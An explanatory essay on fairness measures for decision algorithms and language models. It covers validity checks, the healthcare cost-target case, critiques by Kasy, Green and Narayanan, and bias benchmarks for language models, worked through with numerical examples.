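Content validity means that the measure covers the whole notion. Equal opportunity covers only the claims of qualified applicants, so it can't detect that Rule II treats the unqualified differently. Jacobs and Wallach note that parity formulas could express at most one or two of the four versions of equal opportunity that the philosopher Richard Arneson distinguishes. Content validity also requires the right data, here a sound record of who is qualified, and the right way of combining them. Subtraction treats true positive rates of 10% and 5% the same as rates of 90% and 85%,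 although in the first case a qualified member of the worse-off group is only half as likely to be selected as a qualified member of the other group.

Convergent validity means agreement with accepted measures of the same thing. To check for it, the employer could calculate the gap once from supervisors' ratings and again from sales figures. Agreement is reassuring only if the two sources don't share a flaw. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with those of any other tool that counts arrests as crimes.

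The gap is weakest on discriminant validity, which requires that a measure not reflect things other than what it is meant to measure. Borsboom and colleagues showed that a test can treat equally able people identically and still produce a gap, merely because one group has more people who are only just capable.

Two further checks compare the measure with facts outside the formula. A measure has predictive validity if a large gap helps to predict something else, such as how many of the people rejected from group 2 do well at competing firms. It has hypothesis validity if it supports well-founded expectations. For example, researchers have sent employers matching applications under names typical of different races, and the measure should show larger gaps at the employers who favour one set of names. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the two checks are not clearly distinct.

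Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. When school districts used effectiveness scores to decide which teachers to keep, teachers began to teach to the test. An employer under pressure to close its gap could do so by rejecting more of the qualified people from group 1. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that fairness measures are particularly sensitive to this problem.

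Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a measure that does poorly on one check can still be useful. For example, an employer that knows about the problem of borderline applicants can look at how many each group has before drawing a conclusion from the gap between the groups.

### When the target is wrong

Most fairness measures take the target as given, so they can all miss unfairness caused by a bad target. The best-known example comes from American healthcare, where health systems use algorithms to choose which patients with complex illnesses would benefit most from programmes that give extra help. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such algorithm, which predicted the cost of each patient's care. They compared its predictions with the patients' actual health, which the algorithm did not use, and found that Black patients got lower scores than white patients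 who were equally at risk. *A broader view of discrimination*, another chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, explains that this happens because the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions.

Only 18% of the patients the algorithm selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach point out that one might have expected the opposite pattern, because Black Americans' health is much worse on average. The comparison of equally sick patients is the stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on what share of all the patients were Black.

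A hypothetical example shows how such an algorithm could pass a fairness audit. Suppose two groups each have ten patients with one chronic condition, ten with two, and so on up to six. The hospital spends $2,000 a year per condition on patients in group 1 and $1,500 in group 2. The algorithm predicts costs perfectly and admits everyone who will cost at least $8,000 a year.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
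|---|---|---|
| Conditions a patient needs to get in | 4 | 6 |
| All patients admitted | 30 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Patients costing $8,000 or more admitted | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Patients costing less admitted | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Patients with four or more conditions admitted | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

An auditor who uses cost as the target finds no errors, so separation and sufficiency both hold, but one who uses health finds that the programme misses two thirds of the sickest patients in group 2. Of the three main conditions, only independence fails in both audits, because it doesn't depend on the target. Selection rates are therefore worth checking whenever the target is doubtful, even for someone who doesn't think the rates have to be equal.

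The remedy is a better target, though a perfect one may not exist. A count of diagnosed illnesses is closer to medical need than a bill is, but people who seldom see a doctor also get fewer diagnoses. Group membership can also be hard to measure. Cleary had to identify some Black students from class photographs, and Jacobs and Wallach warn against guessing people's race or gender when those people could report it themselves.

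### When the comparison is wrong

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, imagines a company that promotes the employees who will add most to its profits. Its algorithm predicts that Lakisha is more likely than her colleagues to have children, and that Jamal is more likely to have elderly relatives to look after, which might make them less available outside regular hours. Lakisha and Jamal, who are Black, lose the promotions to their white colleagues Emily and Greg. An economist testifies that the algorithm is unbiased because it maximises profits, as the company intended.

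If the predictions are accurate, the scores can satisfy sufficiency, yet the decision seems unjust to many people. Better data wouldn't help Lakisha and Jamal, since the company has already measured what it wanted to measure. A better measure of health, by contrast, would largely meet the patients' complaint. Someone who blames the target in the promotion case, because a company should reward good work instead of free evenings, is objecting to what the company values, and better measurement wouldn't answer that objection.

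Kasy's second case reverses the first. A university sets a lower cutoff for minority students because few of them have been admitted in the past, and an auditor calls the algorithm biased because it treats applicants with the same predicted grades differently. People who support such policies will think the decision is fair, even though it is biased under the auditor's formula.

A 2018 study of Uber by Cody Cook and colleagues, some of them current or former Uber employees, provides a real example. Women who drove for the company earned 7% less per hour than men. Differences in where people drove, how much experience they had on the platform and how fast they drove accounted for the whole gap. After adjusting for these, women and men earn the same, as conditional demographic parity requires. *A broader view of discrimination* objects that each of the three factors could conceal unfair treatment.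 Women leave the platform far more often than men, possibly because passengers harass them, and so gain less experience. They also avoid some unsafe areas where trips pay better, and passengers may penalise a woman for driving as aggressively as a man. The study did not test whether harassment drives women to leave, but Uber could make harassment easier to report without anyone first deciding whether the pay gap is discrimination.

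### Whose interests the formulas encode

Kasy draws a broader conclusion, that most fairness measures encode the interests of the decision-maker. They excuse a difference between groups when the target explains it, and the decision-maker usually chooses the target. Kasy also offers a proof. Suppose a productive worker is worth 1 to the employer, an unproductive one is worth 0, and the wage is w. Compared with an employer who knows in advance who is productive, a real employer loses on average, per applicant,

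R = w × (share of applicants wrongly hired) + (1 − w) × (share wrongly rejected).

Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of all applicants who are qualified members of group 1 and group 2. Kasy proves that the gap in true positive rates can be no larger than

R / min(w, 1 − w) × (1/q₁ + 1/q₂).

Similar limits apply to the gaps in false positive rates and in both predictive values. All the gaps approach zero as R does. An employer whose profit is close enough to the highest conceivable therefore nearly satisfies both separation and sufficiency.

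With a wage of 0.5, Rule I in the opening example loses 0.1 per applicant. The qualified members of the two groups make up 25% and 10% of all applicants, so the limit on the gap is 0.2 × (4 + 10) = 2.8, or 280 percentage points. No gap can exceed 100 points, so this limit rules out nothing. The formula guarantees a gap below 10 points only if the employer's predictions are nearly perfect, with no more than one mistake in 200 applications. Kleinberg and colleagues had already named perfect prediction as an exception to their impossibility theorem.

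Real employers and lenders maximise profits with imperfect information, so the measures can cost them money. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' study gave up about 7% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity and 20% under equalised odds, so these measures can't simply be restatements of the lender's interests. Kasy's point about the target is more persuasive. A measure that compares only qualified people depends on somebody's view of who is qualified, usually the decision-maker's.

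Kasy exempts demographic parity from the criticism because it doesn't use the target, but would rather ask how decisions affect people's welfare, with more weight on those who are worse off. If welfare is the square root of income, for instance, a promotion worth 10 raises the welfare of someone who earns 30 by 0.85 and of someone who earns 60 by 0.62, so the poorer employee should get it, other things being equal. This approach includes consequences that parity formulas omit. But welfare is also a construct, and someone has to decide how to measure it, whose welfare counts and how much extra weight the worst-off deserve. Kasy also accepts that biased predictions matter as one of the mechanisms that make people's lives unequal.

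### Before and after the decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) objects to any method that considers only the moment of decision. He calls this approach formal fairness and contrasts it with substantive fairness, which aims to end the social hierarchies that surround the decision. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again within two years. A tool that predicted these arrests perfectly would flag exactly those people and satisfy both separation and sufficiency. A court that jailed everyone flagged would still jail 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. Green attributes the difference in risk to past and present discrimination, so in his view the court would be punishing Black communities for conditions that discrimination created.

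Green worries that people who study only the tool will overlook better reforms, even if in this case the tool is fair and the society is not. Some reforms narrow the gap before anyone reaches court, such as the education, housing and welfare programmes that have reduced crime. Others make the decision less harmful. For example, several jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports that reoffending did not rise. Algorithms can also help with such reforms, and some states already use them to clear old criminal records.

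Green presents this as an escape from the impossibility results. The results still hold mathematically, but the measures no longer conflict if base rates converge, and the conflict matters less if a high score brings help instead of jail. Neither reform helps a judge who has to rule now with existing tools and laws. Green concedes that formal methods are appropriate where no entrenched hierarchy is involved, and that the substantive approach provides no precise roadmap. The substantive approach also needs group comparisons, since reformers have to measure the gap in risk to know whether it has narrowed.

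### Fair algorithms or fair organisations

Narayanan argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because its statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, and that one has to examine the whole organisation that uses it. Kentucky's experience supports this. When the state introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although within each county releases rose about equally for both. Judges in mostly white rural counties changed their decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities.

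Suppose, for example, that a rural county has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and an urban county has 20 white and 80 Black. The release rate rises for both groups by 20 percentage points in the rural county and by 5 in the urban one. The courts then release 17 more white defendants and 8 more Black defendants, out of 100 of each. An auditor could not have predicted this difference from the scores alone.

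Narayanan's main example is hiring tools, and he objects to more than the lack of independent audits of whether they work. Some tools score applicants on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Even if such a tool treats every group alike, he thinks it demeans people by making them guess what a machine will score highly. Employers use these tools mostly to fill retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the software engineers who build them, so the burden falls on people with low incomes. An audit of a single tool can't detect this disparity, because its data don't include the engineers. The lack of a validity audit doesn't prove that a tool fails, and Narayanan admits that ordinary interviews aren't very effective either. But the testing *Standards* treat fairness as part of validity, so a vendor that followed them could not offer evidence of one without the other.

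The Kentucky finding is a comparison of release rates between groups, so a simple parity measure revealed the problem when applied to the judges' decisions. This suggests that the mistake lies in applying the measures to the algorithm alone.

Narayanan also maintains a view he set out earlier with Barocas and Hardt, that fairness measures are at best diagnostics. They can alert us that a decision-making system may be discriminatory, but we should not treat them as constraints to satisfy. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* describes the statistical criteria as ways to highlight differences between groups, and treats why those differences matter as a separate moral question.

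Rule II, with false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.05, shows the practical difference. An employer who investigates the gap will discover the extra check that only group 2 has to pass. An employer who only has to equalise the rates can leave the check in place and add the lottery described earlier, which hires 12 more unqualified people. However, nobody has to act on a diagnostic, as with New York's impact ratios.

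There is also a political argument for measuring bias. Narayanan acknowledges that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in thousands of scattered human decisions, and that this drew new attention to old injustices. He also credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with some repairs, such as changes to Facebook's ad targeting and to a British police risk tool, after concerns that the tool flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Campaigners have had much less success in winning explanations and appeals for individuals, partly because of the cost of staffing appeals, and partly because a missing right of appeal doesn't produce a headline figure like ProPublica's, and complaints without numbers are easier to ignore. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and with no chance to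 appeal. The resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021.

### Studies without the people they concern

Researchers could learn more about what their measures miss by asking the people an algorithm assesses, but they almost never do. *How is fairness measured in practice?*, by Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, reviewed 312 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2015 and March 2025, that evaluated algorithms on real-world data.

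| | Studies (of 312) |
|---|---|
| Treated fairness as no more than the absence of bias | 254 |
| Justified the choice of measure by citing earlier use | 235 |
| Gave evidence that the measure was valid in its context | 15 |
| Compared the algorithm with human decisions | 8 |
| Involved people who apply the algorithm | 2 |
| Involved people to whom someone applies it | 0 |

The studies used 144 mathematically distinct measures, but those based on the confusion matrix accounted for four fifths of all uses. The zero in the last row may be slightly too low, because a team can consult people without mentioning it in the paper, and the review does not cover companies' internal tests. Even so, a researcher who cites only earlier use of a measure has carried out none of Jacobs and Wallach's checks.

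Experiments on public opinion, such as the one in which online workers chose between bail models, don't fill this gap because they mostly record what onlookers think of a hypothetical decision. Jacobs and Wallach argue that debating fairness in mathematical terms hides the choice of values from the people it affects most. Such debate may also keep researchers from learning plain facts. For example, patients who had put off treatment because they couldn't get to a clinic or pay for it could have told the developers of the healthcare algorithm that a low bill is not a sign of good health.

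## Surveys of fairness in language models

All the measures described so far start from a decision about a person. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text, often without making a decision about anyone. Suppose parents ask a model for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to be an engineer, and the child is nearly always a boy. The model is not deciding anything about a real person, so there is no decision D. An invented child has no correct sex, so there is no target Y. The people affected are those who hear the stories and perhaps girls in general, so it is unclear whose rates to compare.

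Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, loans or other goods unfairly. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group. Most tests of language models concern representational harm, whereas the fairness formulas from Cleary onwards concerned allocation.

### What researchers meant by bias

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. They searched the field's main archive for "bias" or "fairness", followed citations in both directions and checked the leading conferences. They read each paper and recorded separately which harms motivated it and which harms its technique addressed. A paper could count in several categories, and their table of results omits 20 surveys and frameworks.

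| Concern | Papers motivated by it | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

The mismatch is worst in the first row, where many papers warned that stereotypes in a model could distort the screening of job applications, but hardly any measured this effect. About a third of the papers objected to bias because it would make a system less accurate, with no apparent moral concern.

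Papers also used the word "bias" for different problems. Some papers on racial bias examined whether a model associates Black people's names with unpleasant words, and others examined whether a filter for offensive posts wrongly flags tweets in African-American English. The first problem affects people mentioned in a text and the second affects people who write, so fixing one may do nothing for the other. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state what behaviour is harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

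Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers published over ten years and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical one. The paper gives both 74 and 94 as the number of those 155 published in the last five years. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) found clear moral reasoning in 45% of the papers it reviewed. The two reviews counted different things, so comparing them can't show whether practice got better or worse.

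### Three places to measure

The most detailed survey of the measures, by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, sorts them by what they take from the model: its internal representations, the probabilities it gives to words, or the text it writes. The choice is partly practical, because outsiders can often see only the text. The following pair of sentences shows how each kind works:

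- The man is an engineer.
- The woman is an engineer.

A model represents a sentence internally as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings shows how similar they are, with 1 as the maximum. One test, adapted from a psychological test of unconscious associations, calculates for each sentence a

s(a) = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words.

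Suppose this is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for the sentence about the man and 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.1 for the one about the woman. The tester repeats the calculation for many sentences about men and women, then computes

effect size = (average s for men − average s for women) / standard deviation of all s.

If the averages are 0.2 and −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the effect size is 1.5. By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large.

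The second kind of measure uses probabilities. The CrowS-Pairs test hides each word that the two sentences share, one at a time, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden word u. A sentence S then scores

g(S) = Σ log P(u | the other words in S).

Suppose the model gives "engineer" a probability of 0.04 in the first sentence and 0.01 in the second, and the other words' probabilities don't differ. The first sentence scores higher by log 4, or about 1.39, so the pair counts as one preference for the stereotype. Over many pairs, an ideal model prefers the stereotype half the time. The count ignores the size of the preference, so probabilities of 0.0101 and 0.0100 would count the same. Gallegos and colleagues add that it isn't obvious why choosing stereotypes exactly half the time would be fair.

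The third kind scores the text the model writes. The tester has the model continue each sentence several times, and a second program scores how positive each continuation is, from 0 to 1. Counterfactual sentiment bias is the earthmover distance between the two sets of scores, a distance Dwork and colleagues also used. Suppose four continuations about the man all score 0.5, while those about the woman score 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Both sets average 0.5, so comparing averages shows no difference, but the earthmover distance is 0.3.

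The second program may have biases of its own. Some sentiment programs, for example, wrongly rate statements about disabled people as negative. A positivity score can also miss bias in the content of an answer. In an illustration by Gallegos and colleagues, a model advises a male data engineer to look for useful data sources and a female one to develop technical skills, and both answers could be equally positive.

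### Do the measures agree?

The three kinds of measure do not always agree, so a developer cannot simply use whichever is easiest. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that the word-based version of the embedding test did not reliably predict bias in applications, partly because researchers had measured different biases in the embeddings and the applications. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) used matching words for both, the correlation became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed close to zero for detecting hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found no correlation (r² = 0.025) when the internal measure and the application used different datasets.

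Some measures do better than others. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that one variant of the embedding test correlated strongly with bias in classifying short biographies, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. The best recent result is in *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026), which normalises each word's probability against those of a set of alternatives. For 399 words, its measure of pleasantness correlated 0.73 with the ratings the same model gave when asked. But few of the words related to social groups, and the model was small by current standards.

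Measuring bias from a model's word probabilities need not conflict with measuring it from the text the model writes. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bias in Language Models* that if a model writes the next word thousands of times, the share of "he" approaches the probability of "he". Whether the test resembles real use matters more. They compared three standard kinds of test with three realistic tasks, all about gender and occupation, on seven models. The tasks were to write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and exercises for people learning English.

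The model that scored as least biased on the standard tests was the best choice for the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. Results on the realistic tasks also correlated little with each other, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write stereotyped exercises. Seven models are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but a company that chooses a model by its standard bias test score still learns little about how the model will behave in the company's product.

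### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) review the standard approaches to fairness in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* and conclude that none carries over to a general-purpose model. They argue that this is the main difficulty and that better tests would not remove it.

A language model cannot be blind to group membership because the information is all through its training text. A lender can delete a column headed "sex", but group information is harder to remove from ordinary text. In an example from Anthis and colleagues, Alice finds a South American trip easy because of her Portuguese upbringing, so removing the mention of Portugal would also remove the reason the trip was easy. Models can also guess people's age, location and gender from their Reddit posts.

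Individual fairness would need a measure of similarity for every task, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal diagram for each. Whether a model satisfies a group measure depends on the population. Suppose a model recommends everyone with a university degree. It satisfies demographic parity in a city where 40% of each group has a degree, but not in one where the shares are 40% and 20%. The relevant attributes also vary by task. A lender should probably ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, so removing this information for one user can harm another.

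A system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair. Suppose two programs each approve half of every group, and an employer hires only people whom both approve. If the programs approve the same half of group 1 but opposite halves of group 2, the employer hires half of group 1 and nobody from group 2.

Chatbots raise a newer problem of fairness to the people who supply information. A search engine can give websites about coffee a fair share of visitors, but a chatbot that explains how to roast coffee beans may send visitors to none of them. That would satisfy a parity formula, since every website gets the same number of visitors, but it wouldn't help any of them.

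Some of these difficulties are old, since the makers of the SAT couldn't know how each college would use it either. The argument is a good reason to distrust any claim that a model is fair in general, but people can still measure fairness in one particular use. Anthis and colleagues recommend doing that, and want developers to share data on how people use their models. They acknowledge that their argument is not a mathematical proof, and that someone may invent a framework that avoids the problems.

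### When a difference is correct

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 earlier benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing language models) counted any difference between groups as bias. But some differences are correct. For example, US law may require a shop that bans headwear for staff to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap.

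Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer singles out one of two groups in half of the questions and treats both the same in the other half. Four benchmarks cover facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. In the other four, the right answer depends on values, as in questions about who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

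Suppose that on the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, a model picks the right group 600 times, picks the wrong group 300 times and sees no difference 100 times. On the 1,000 where they don't differ, it wrongly picks a group 200 times. The two scores are

difference awareness = 600 / 1,000 = 0.6

contextual awareness = 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75.

Difference awareness falls when a model misses real differences, and the second score falls when it reports differences that don't exist. The second score leaves out the 300 wrong picks, so it is higher than standard precision, which would be 600/1,100, or 0.55. A model that always answered "no difference" would score zero on difference awareness but get full marks on a benchmark that counts every difference as bias.

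Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on existing fairness benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was.

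The factual questions are strong evidence that treating everyone identically can be a mistake. The other questions are easier to dispute because their answers depend on values. For example, one benchmark covers whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit particular groups, and an opponent of affirmative action would mark the answers differently. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they share instead of averaging all eight.

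### What recent surveys and tests report

New surveys keep appearing, but they have not settled on a measure. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) found no clear agreement on which definition to apply where. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) compares 24 benchmarks by origin, scope, content and intended use, and warns that biases in the benchmarks can affect the conclusions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides the subject into definitions, measurement and repair, and also covers models that handle images. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers only recommendation, and traces unfairness to the model's training, the user's prompt, the explanations the model writes, and feedback from earlier recommendations.

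Figures on recent models come mainly from separate studies. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) converted existing benchmarks to ask each question in two ways. One way is to ask, yes or no, whether a school should hire Mary as a mathematics teacher, and then ask the same about James. The other is to ask which of the two the school should hire. For each question, they subtract the probability of an answer favouring one side from the probability of an answer favouring the other, and then average the differences. The sizes of the gender gaps for one recent model, Qwen3.6-35B, are as follows.

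| Benchmark | Asked separately | Forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet (stereotyped sentences) | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| RedditBias (stereotyped sentences) | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| BBQ (questions the text can't answer) | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| DiscrimEvalGen (who gets an advantage) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| DecodingTrust (who made a toxic remark) | 0.80 | 0.88 |

A gap of 0.69 in a forced choice means that the model gave the stereotyped answer about 85% of the time. The direction of the gap varies. The models in the study tended to favour women when assigning advantages and to attribute toxic remarks to men.

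Forcing a model to choose between two people can turn a very small preference into a large measured gap. Suppose a model recommends James 71% of the time and Mary 70% when asked about each alone. If it always chooses James when it has to pick one, the gap in how often they are recommended rises from 0.01 to 1. The larger gap is the relevant one for Mary if a school uses the model to choose between applicants, but it isn't evidence of a stronger prejudice.

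The two ways of asking gave similar results when the text contained enough information to answer. When it didn't, asking the models to reason step by step made their forced choices more biased. Letting them decline reduced the number of choices, but those they still made were skewed. Larger models showed larger gaps. The main analysis covered ten publicly available models with at most 120 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

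*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) also found more bias in larger models, and less after training to follow instructions. Its audit used 1.9 billion data points and mostly covered attitudes to politicians, countries and companies. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on combinations of attributes and found that outcomes can be uneven even when measured disparities are low.

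### Ranking job applicants

An employer can still use the older measures when a language model makes a defined decision. Gallegos and colleagues say that definitions such as equalized odds apply "without modification" when a model sorts people or texts into classes. If the employer in the opening example has a model shortlist its 200 applicants, each applicant again has a group and a decision, and those whose later work the employer can judge also have a target.

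Suppose the employer asks the model about each applicant separately, and it shortlists 40 of the 50 qualified people in group 1 and 16 of the 20 in group 2. Both true positive rates are 80%. The employer then asks the same model to rank everyone and shortlists the top names, which include 45 of the qualified people in group 1 and 12 in group 2. The rates are now 90% and 60%. The employer can detect this problem using equal opportunity, without inspecting the model or defining bias in language.

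The employer can also submit every application again with only the name changed. If the shortlist stays the same, the model is probably not reacting to names, and the gap must come from something else, such as the schools people attended or breaks in their careers. The gap may still be unfair, but the employer can now look for its cause in those other parts of the application.

The test still has the usual problems, including unreliable records of who is qualified and small numbers in group 2. Its result applies only to this model with these instructions and similar applicants, so the employer has to repeat the test when any of them changes. If the model also writes the employer's rejection letters, those need a different test, because equal true positive rates don't show whether the letters are more condescending to one group.
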